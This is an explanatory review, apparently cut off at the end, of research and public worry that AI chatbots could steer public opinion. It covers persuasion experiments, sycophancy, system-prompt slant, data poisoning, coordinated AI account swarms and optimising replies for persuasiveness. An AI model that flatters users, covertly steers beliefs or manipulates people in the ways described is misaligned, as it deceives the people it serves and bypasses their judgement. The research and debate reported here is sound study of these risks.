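# The concern that AI could control or reshape human thinking and public discourse

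## What people fear and how influence is measured

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. People converse with them through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many email programs and search engines now include them. The models can answer questions, draft letters and argue a case. Politicians, religious leaders and researchers worry that this gives someone power over what people say and believe, or that the models influence people without anyone directing them. The worry has several versions that rest on different mechanisms, so evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

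### The forms of the concern

Substitution occurs when machine-produced words or views replace what a person would have said. For example, a tenant who dislikes a building plan asks a chatbot for an objection and sends it to the council unchanged. The letter is fluent and makes four arguments, only one of which the tenant had thought of. The historian Yuval Noah Harari extends this idea to private thought in an Oxford lecture, which InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026) summarises. Harari argued that until now, every phrase in a person's mind came from their own thinking or from other people. He said machines will soon make more and more of these phrases, much as factories now make most furniture. He did not call this bad in itself, but argued that whatever makes the sentences in people's heads controls those who identify with them.

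In correction, a person writes the text and AI changes its wording, tone or content, or suggests changes. For example, a parent types an angry email to a school, and the writing assistant suggests replacing "I am furious" with "I have some concerns". One softened email matters little, but if millions of people accept the same suggestion, complaints in general may become milder, and opinions that are hard to put politely may go unsaid.

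Steering means that a government, company or campaign uses AI to move people's beliefs in a direction it has chosen. For example, a chatbot's operator might set it up to favour the employer when someone asks why the trains are on strike. The forms of influence can overlap, as when a writing assistant supplies people's words and also steers their beliefs by suggesting only sentences that favour one side of a debate.

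AI can also shift people's beliefs when no company or government intends it. One cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a man might tell a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, and it replies that he is in the right. He adds more detail the next day, and it agrees again. By the end of the week, he is more certain than he would have been if he had talked to a friend instead.

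### Who voices it, and whom they fear

People who warn that AI could steer public thinking disagree about who would do the steering. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, fears that the state would. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him from a podcast episode by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), released on 3 November. Sacks thought that "woke AI", a common conservative complaint about chatbots, made the problem sound trivial. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that distorts answers and "rewrites history in real time" to suit whoever is in power.

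Sacks returned to the theme in June 2026, after leaving that post. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the AI companies, and *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports Sacks's reply on X. Sacks wrote that a "central government AI" would do more than moderate posts and that "it will curate reality". He expected it to enforce ideological conformity and to make benefits depend on approved behaviour. A moderator removes what someone has already said, whereas whoever controls a chatbot decides much of what people hear when they ask it questions. Sanders wants public ownership partly so that the government can block company decisions that would harm Americans, but Sacks sees that ownership as the danger. His alarm does not extend to AI in general. In September 2026, in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to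 AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of harm from AI was "becoming a panic".

Pope Leo XIV is more troubled by companies, and by what people do to themselves. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal teaching letter, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital in the industrial age. The Vatican published it ten days later.

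Leo XIV (2026) had set out his fears for speech and thought in January, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. He writes that only "a handful of companies" stand behind the technology, and that such concentrated control can subtly influence behaviour and even rewrite history, including the Church's, often without people noticing. He also worries about judgement, arguing that people who treat AI as an all-knowing friend and skip the effort of thinking will gradually lose the ability to think and become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts". He describes chatbots as excessively "affectionate" and always available, which is close to the problem of sycophancy. He calls for guiding the technology and says plainly that the task is not to stop it. The message's only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, so its empirical claims, such as that chatbots are surprisingly good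 at covert persuasion, need support from other sources.

Secular critics of the technology's owners go further. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026), the Harvard historian Jill Lepore warns of an "artificial state" in which a technology elite puts corporate control ahead of democratic government. Akrawi, writing from the socialist left in *The silent bomb* (2026), argues that under capitalism AI already shapes the consciousness of billions and directs their attention and behaviour to serve the system's logic. This claim requires only competition for profit, not a plot, so it is harder to test than an accusation that a particular firm biased a particular answer.

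Others fear outsiders who misuse the models. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same thing at the same time. A swarm could post one opinion in many communities, worded to suit each, until it looked like the majority view. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this could change people's minds, because people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They call these pathways conditional, since the effects depend on platforms that reward coordinated messages and could weaken if the public moved towards verified outlets.

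### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that most attempts at mass persuasion have small effects. Many people never see the message. Those who do often already agree with it, distrust the sender, or forget it within days, and in a contested campaign the other side is sending messages too. Schroeder and colleagues themselves give the example of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

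People disagree about why the effect was so small. Schroeder and colleagues point to the cost and slow pace of human labour, limits that AI removes. They add that the agency also aimed to sow distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout would miss. A sceptic can answer that the limit was people's attention rather than labour, and that cheaper text does not create more attention. That argument applies less clearly to chatbots, since people come to them with questions and read the replies.

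The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, takes a position between the two camps. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, AI-generated content measurably changes beliefs in experiments, but there is still little evidence that it manipulates people at scale. Such content is difficult to detect in practice, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a harm that is easy to observe.

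### What determines a chatbot's answers

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage gives somebody a different kind of influence over the result. They first collect and filter text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes this text and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next fragment better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The opinions, stereotypes and gaps in the text affect those numbers without anyone choosing them. Outsiders can also try to influence the model through its training data. Schroeder and colleagues cite a pro-Kremlin network named "Pravda", which copies its articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit. They infer that the articles are meant for the programs that gather training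 data.

A pre-trained model can continue a text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Further training, called post-training, makes it usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise outputs that do not. People write the examples and decide which answers count as good, and a developer can use these choices to make a model more cautious, more persuasive, or more inclined to one political side. Post-training can also make a model sycophantic unintentionally, because it rewards agreement if the people who rate answers tend to prefer being agreed with.

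A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. It can set a persona, forbid a subject or tell the chatbot to promote a view. Because it is applied after training and does not change the model's internal numbers, an operator can write or withdraw it in minutes. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused it to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated replies. Operators also add filters and web search, which affect what users read even when the underlying model stays the same. Outsiders can see little of this. Companies publish limited and inconsistent information about their training data and methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they keep updating their products after release.

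### Persuasion and manipulation

Honest persuasion usually gives people reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. A chatbot that argues for a vaccine by citing trial results is persuading. If it invents a dying patient to frighten the user, it is manipulating, even if the vaccine is a good idea.

Persuasion can be overt or covert regardless of whether its claims are true. Overt persuasion argues openly for a position, while covert persuasion slips the arguments into a conversation about something else. A chatbot can argue openly with made-up statistics, or it can work a sponsor's true selling points into advice about back pain. Definitions of manipulation differ on whether to include the second case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns tools for exposing manipulative chatbots, counts any covert steering of a user's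 beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective as manipulation. The back pain advice meets that definition although every sentence in it is true, but a researcher who looks only for falsehoods would not flag it. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of "manipulation" in the same transcript without either being wrong.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most experiments on persuasion ask people to rate their opinion on a scale, often from 0 to 100, before and after they encounter the AI. A change between the two ratings is weak evidence on its own, because opinions also drift over time and respond to the news. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is no better, since the two groups differ in age, schooling and much else. Researchers therefore assign people to groups at random, which should make the groups alike on average in everything except their experience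 with the AI. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

Suppose 2,000 people rate their support for a carbon tax. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the tax, and the other half talk to one that discusses cooking. Both groups average 50 beforehand. Afterwards the tax group averages 56 and the cooking group 51. The effect of the argument is 56 − 51 = 5 points, rather than the tax group's full 6-point rise, because the cooking group rose by a point without hearing an argument for the tax.

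Studies use different scales, so researchers often make results comparable by dividing the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD here is 25, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD, the same as a shift of 0.3 on a seven-step scale with an SD of 1.5. The SD also affects how precise the estimate is. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error, the usual size of a chance difference between the groups, is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.1 points, so the true effect plausibly lies between about 3 and 7. With 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 5 points, and a 5-point effect could easily be due to chance.

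Percentage points measure the difference between two shares. If everyone who scores above 50 counts as a supporter, and that includes 52% of the cooking group and 60% of the tax group, then support is 8 percentage points higher in the tax group. It is also about 15% higher, since 60 is about 15% more than 52, and a headline writer may well choose the larger number. Both figures are different from the average shift of 5 points on the attitude scale, which could mean that everyone shifted by 5 points or that one person in ten shifted by 50.

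The meaning of such a number also depends on when the effect was measured, what the chatbot was compared with, and how it changed people's beliefs. An effect measured a minute after the conversation may be gone in a month. A chatbot that changes beliefs more than a conversation about cooking does may not change them more than a leaflet would. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses belief shift as a measurable near-term effect of manipulation, but honest argument shifts beliefs too, so to tell the two apart a researcher has to know what instructions the chatbot had and read what it wrote.

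### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that slight nudges add up across a society, but not that the assumptions hold. A survey experiment randomly assigns people a task, such as one conversation, and measures their opinions before and after. It can show that the conversation caused a change, but only in people whom the researchers have asked to pay attention. Field experiments randomly assign people going about their ordinary activities, and can show whether an effect survives distraction and competing messages. Measurements of text and use show how far AI wording has spread and what people ask chatbots about, but seldom whether anyone's beliefs changed. An audit systematically puts the same set of questions to a chatbot and can expose slant, refusals or a sudden change in its answers, but it does not show that any reader came to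 agree. A documented case shows that somebody did something at least once, which refutes the claim that nobody would, but it does not show how often the same thing happens unnoticed.

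## Theories of how AI could shift what a whole society thinks

### Reaching people and convincing them

A chatbot that changes minds in an experiment may not change public opinion, because few people may ever talk to it about politics. The political scientist John Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treats opinion change as two steps in which a person receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The average change in a population is the share of people the message reaches multiplied by the average change among those people. Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches one voter in ten and moves those voters 3 points on a 100-point scale. The average across all voters moves 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. To move that average by 3 points, the campaign would have to reach every voter, or move the tenth it reaches by 30 points.

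According to Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, as summarised in the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but also resist more of them, because they know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their own politics. To use invented numbers again, a message might reach 90% of the most attentive voters and convince 10% of those, or 9% of the group. It might reach only 10% of the least attentive voters and convince 80% of those, or 8% of the group. If it reaches half of the voters in between and convinces half of those, it wins over 25% of that group.

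Chatbots could weaken both barriers, since people seek them out and their answers carry no party label to put users on guard. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that whoever offers the cheapest or most popular model could influence its users, who, unlike newspaper readers, never chose a partisan source.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter if it recruited people to talk to a chatbot, compared with $100 if it used YouTube advertisements. The comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life while advertisements keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would be much cheaper than the chatbot, at about $7 per persuaded voter.

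Reaching people was the bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. But these figures are for a campaign that has to find an audience. A company whose chatbot people use every day already has one, and only field experiments can show how much it could sway those users.

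### If persuasion becomes cheap

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models what a ruling elite would do if persuasion became cheaper. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies and needs at least half of the public to support that policy. Its preference may change in the next period. The elite can pay to shift public support, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

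In the model, the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a divided public is easier to swing if the elite later changes its mind. If 90% of people support a policy and the elite later wants the opposite, it must win over 40% of the public, compared with only 2% if 52% support the policy. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster the elite moves people towards division. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only that the public is evenly split; the two halves need not dislike each other.

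When two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split is risky because the rival can tip it just as cheaply. The elite in power may therefore build a majority so large that reversing it would cost the rival more than it is worth. Suppose that reversing the policy is worth 1 to the rival, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*² (both numbers are invented). The rival would shift at most 20% of the public, because 25 × 0.2² = 1, so a majority of 70% is safe. If AI cuts the cost to 6.25*x*², the rival would shift up to 40%, and only a 90% majority is safe. Once the cost falls below 4*x*², even unanimous support offers no protection. Falling costs can thus encourage elites to build consensus at first, but later remove their reason to do so. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, very low costs also lead to an even split.

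This theory describes what elites would want, and it assumes that they can pay to change public opinion and that AI makes this cheaper. It also assumes that only the elite in power can persuade people, so no one argues against it. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) bears on the first assumption. In it, Zaller still defends the two-step model from his earlier book but thinks he overstated leaders' power. He argues that partisans often repeat their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote, and that politicians often follow public attitudes, such as hatred of taxes, because they cannot easily change them.

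### If people and models learn from each other

Beliefs could also converge without anyone steering them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who use a language model while trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements. The language model learns from everyone's current beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which people mistake for independent evidence. A woman who thinks the number is about 40 grows more confident after getting an answer that her own opinion helped to shape, and the language model then learns from her increased confidence.

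The outcome depends on how much weight the language model gives to each person's belief (λ₁) and how much each person gives to the model's (λ₂), where 1 means as much as one's own. In a group of *N* members, one of them the model, people find the true number if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no more than 1. Above 1, they almost certainly never do, because the recycled confidence multiplies with every round and soon outweighs the real evidence, which accumulates one measurement at a time. With 100 people, the group crosses this threshold when both weights are just over 0.1. A single user can also get stuck in such a loop, for instance with a chatbot that agrees too readily.

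A large population does not automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The people in the model never compare what they have heard or realise that the group's own opinions are being repeated back to them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, work against this effect.

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people consulting an authority about four disputes from a Reddit forum. Opinion settled near one extreme on all four. The copies had been told how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it. Qiu and colleagues then looked at a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned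 downwards when a new version of the model replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and they are not certain why the drops occurred.

### If people stop working things out

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI advice could reduce what a society knows. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much risk one saver can bear. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they ignore that benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make. When an AI agent gives good personal advice, each person benefits at first but has less reason to make that effort, so the shared stock of knowledge shrinks.

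If people cut back their effort sharply enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate advice therefore benefits society only up to a point, beyond which it does harm. The MIT Stone Center summarises the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people have learned would also help, and in the model they have no such downside.

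The most important quantity is how sharply people cut back, but the model's creators did not estimate it, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. However, Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved into private chats, and that programmers may spend the time they save on harder problems, which could add to public knowledge.

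Critics also object to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves mention AI's help in designing new proteins, and in one extension of their model AI generates some knowledge, so general knowledge doesn't fall all the way to zero. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it has no older people who pass on what they know. The mechanism is plausible for places like Stack Overflow, where people used to work out answers in public, but the evidence falls well short of supporting a fall to zero across a whole society.

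### One model, millions of users

When many people guess at something, their errors partly cancel, because some guess too high and others too low. Suppose 10,000 people each make a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average guess will typically be off by 10 ÷ √10,000 = 0.1 points. If everyone also picks up the same 5-point error from a chatbot, the average will be off by about 5 points, however many people take part. Political slant could work the same way, because people lean in different directions but a popular chatbot may lean the same way in every conversation. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that human beliefs could come to depend on the beliefs of the few people who run such systems.

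Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this argument mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, people average the opinions of those around them, while an AI system gathers opinions from the whole population and feeds back a summary. If the system retrains quickly, it learns from opinions it has just influenced, and an already dominant majority can gain more weight. With such fast retraining, no choice of training data reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. Slower retraining can help, and so can local systems that specialise in a topic. Replacing these local systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic, though the result doesn't show whether they become better informed about others.

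*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends competition, because models that lean in different directions could offset each other. That requires the models to differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters,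 and ten different models to only about 2.2.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question what such agreement means. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students can do so without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so they cannot tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models share.

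People also don't necessarily adopt the models' errors. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no detectable influence on human forecasts after accounting for forecasters moving towards the truth anyway. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and its forecasters were unusually skilled.

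Competition probably protects better against deliberate steering than against errors that all models share. If one company slants its chatbot, critics can put the same question to a rival's chatbot and publish the difference. This makes the slant easier to detect than a rumour that spreads through private conversations. Detection is harder if the chatbot tailors the slant to each user, and exposing it changes little if people stay with the cheapest product.

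Rival messages can also offset AI persuasion. Zaller's 1991 model has two opposing streams of communication, and *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory, explains that the direction of opinion change depends on their relative intensity. If an opponent reaches the same tenth of voters and moves them 3 points back, the 0.3-point gain disappears. AI that helps both sides equally may therefore produce more messages without shifting opinion overall. Persuasion is harder to offset when one side controls a chatbot that people consult in private, because the opponent has no part in the conversation.

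### Whether accurate influence can wrong people

Influence might wrong people even when it makes their beliefs more accurate. The argument rests on epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs through their own judgement. Suppose a man wrongly thinks crime in his town is rising. A chatbot has learned that he prides himself on being hard-headed, so it tells him that hard-headed people know crime is falling. He now believes something true, but he has no good reason to believe it, and the same trick would have convinced him of something false.

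*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes autonomy as reaching conclusions one would authentically endorse as one's own. On that view, a system that steers people towards what it predicts is good for them may be manipulating them in a subtler way. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI rhetoric tends to weaken people's ownership of their views, and proposes Socratic questioning to help them examine those views for themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that polished, confident answers encourage passive acceptance.

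The best reply is that giving people reasons respects their autonomy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues this about rational persuasion, which appeals to a person's capacity to reason. If the chatbot had shown the man the police figures and explained how the police collected them, he could have checked them and disagreed. People learn most of what they know from others, and a good teacher does not wrong pupils by correcting them. This reply does not answer the objection to the flattering trick, but it defeats the broader claim that any influence by AI violates autonomy.

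Even good arguments may sometimes be objectionable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports the philosopher Akhlaghi's view that people have a right to discover who they will become through choices such as having a child, and that rational persuasion can intrude on that right. A more common problem is that users never check the good reasons a chatbot gives them, because it is usually right. Patients trust doctors similarly, but they can ask for a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere. The objection to trusting chatbots this way is therefore strongest where every available chatbot would give the same answer.

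## Experiments in which a chatbot argues openly for a position

### A typical experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments of this kind. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and several universities, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues.

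As in the carbon tax example, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a randomly chosen control group that had no persuasive conversation. They instructed the chatbot to defend a particular position using one of eight strategies. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with it and could exchange up to ten. They were paid the same if they stopped at two, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

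The average effect across all versions of the chatbot was 9.4 points. Part of this came from the conversation itself. A 200-word argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

### Size, training and instructions

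Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were moderately more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power that developers used for pre-training added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. If persuasive power depended mainly on size, it would belong to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

Post-training can matter more than model size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Outsiders cannot tell which change in post-training made the difference, or whether OpenAI knew it had made the model more persuasive.

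Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Training them to imitate successful conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would move the reader. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two freely downloadable Llama models. The smaller of the two rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

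Persuasion training increased the effect by as much as 51%. It helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, perhaps because their draft replies are so similar that there is less to gain from choosing among them. The result for the small model matters more to the question of who could steer opinion, because some small models run on a laptop and a group that trains its own can ignore the limits large companies put on theirs.

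The chatbot's instructions also made a difference. A chatbot told only "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people 8.3 points, while one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques that psychologists favour did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. They included moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens before arguing. These techniques may still work for human persuaders, since people may not believe a chatbot is really listening.

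Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings could shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start.

### Why facts seem to matter

To find out why the information prompt worked, the team used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the versions of the chatbot, and for 75% among models whose developers had done the post-training. The settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make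 their claims less accurate.

These figures are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a chatbot that cites more facts may also write longer replies or sound more expert. A better test is to remove the facts and see whether the effect shrinks.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment during three national elections. In the 2024 American presidential campaign, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians, using chatbots that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and with 2,118 Poles, using chatbots that argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

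These experiments had no neutral control group. Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of both. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the gap was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved people only about 5 points from their own earlier ratings.

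David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents changed how they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Candidates' net gains were smaller. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot raised the share of people who would vote for Carney by 5.0 percentage points, and a pro-Poilievre chatbot allowed to cite facts raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points.

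In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025) put this at about four times the average effect of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. Rand told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

The American effects may have been smaller because people had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Another experiment, in Massachusetts, fits this explanation. About 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters can have had long-held views. Among the 193 without extreme opinions, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against it. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards it, although that result comes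 from only 99 people, including the control group.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some chatbots an instruction to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The gap between the opposing groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a count of claims. It also partly answers a referee's objection in the journal's review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that the draft had only correlations to show which strategies worked. But the instruction removed reasoning along with facts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning.

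The evidence that the effects last is weaker. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and report that 34% of the effect on candidate preference remained, based on how much of each person's immediate change was still present. If the 16% who did not return had all gone back to their original opinions, the figure would be 25%. A direct comparison of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at follow-up showed a gap of less than 1 point, which could be due to chance. The pro-Harris group was still about 3 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Harris, but the pro-Trump group was no more likely to intend to vote for Trump.

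### Chatbots against skilled people

A chatbot that shifts opinions by 10 points would be less remarkable if a good human arguer could do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, three of them on British policy issues, with 18,978 conversations in total. Participants typed to a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive AIs were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the information prompt from the earlier study.

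The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

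| Human persuaders | Number | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, and no individual did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

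The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

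The AI only tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as much as a debater and take about as long. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. The restricted version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it had understood them.

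The AI therefore probably won by delivering more material, not through special insight into people. It is still unclear why more material persuades. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The limit also changed the length and pace of the replies, not just the number of claims. The platform restricted the human debaters too, since they could not paste in text or type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs might do better than they did.

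Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants from the three policy experiments again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was down to 1.5 points. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months, but a campaign that used AI to persuade people in the spring would have little of its advantage left by winter.

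### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Advertisements are a more practical comparison than world-champion debaters, because political campaigns buy advertisements and rarely have access to such debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

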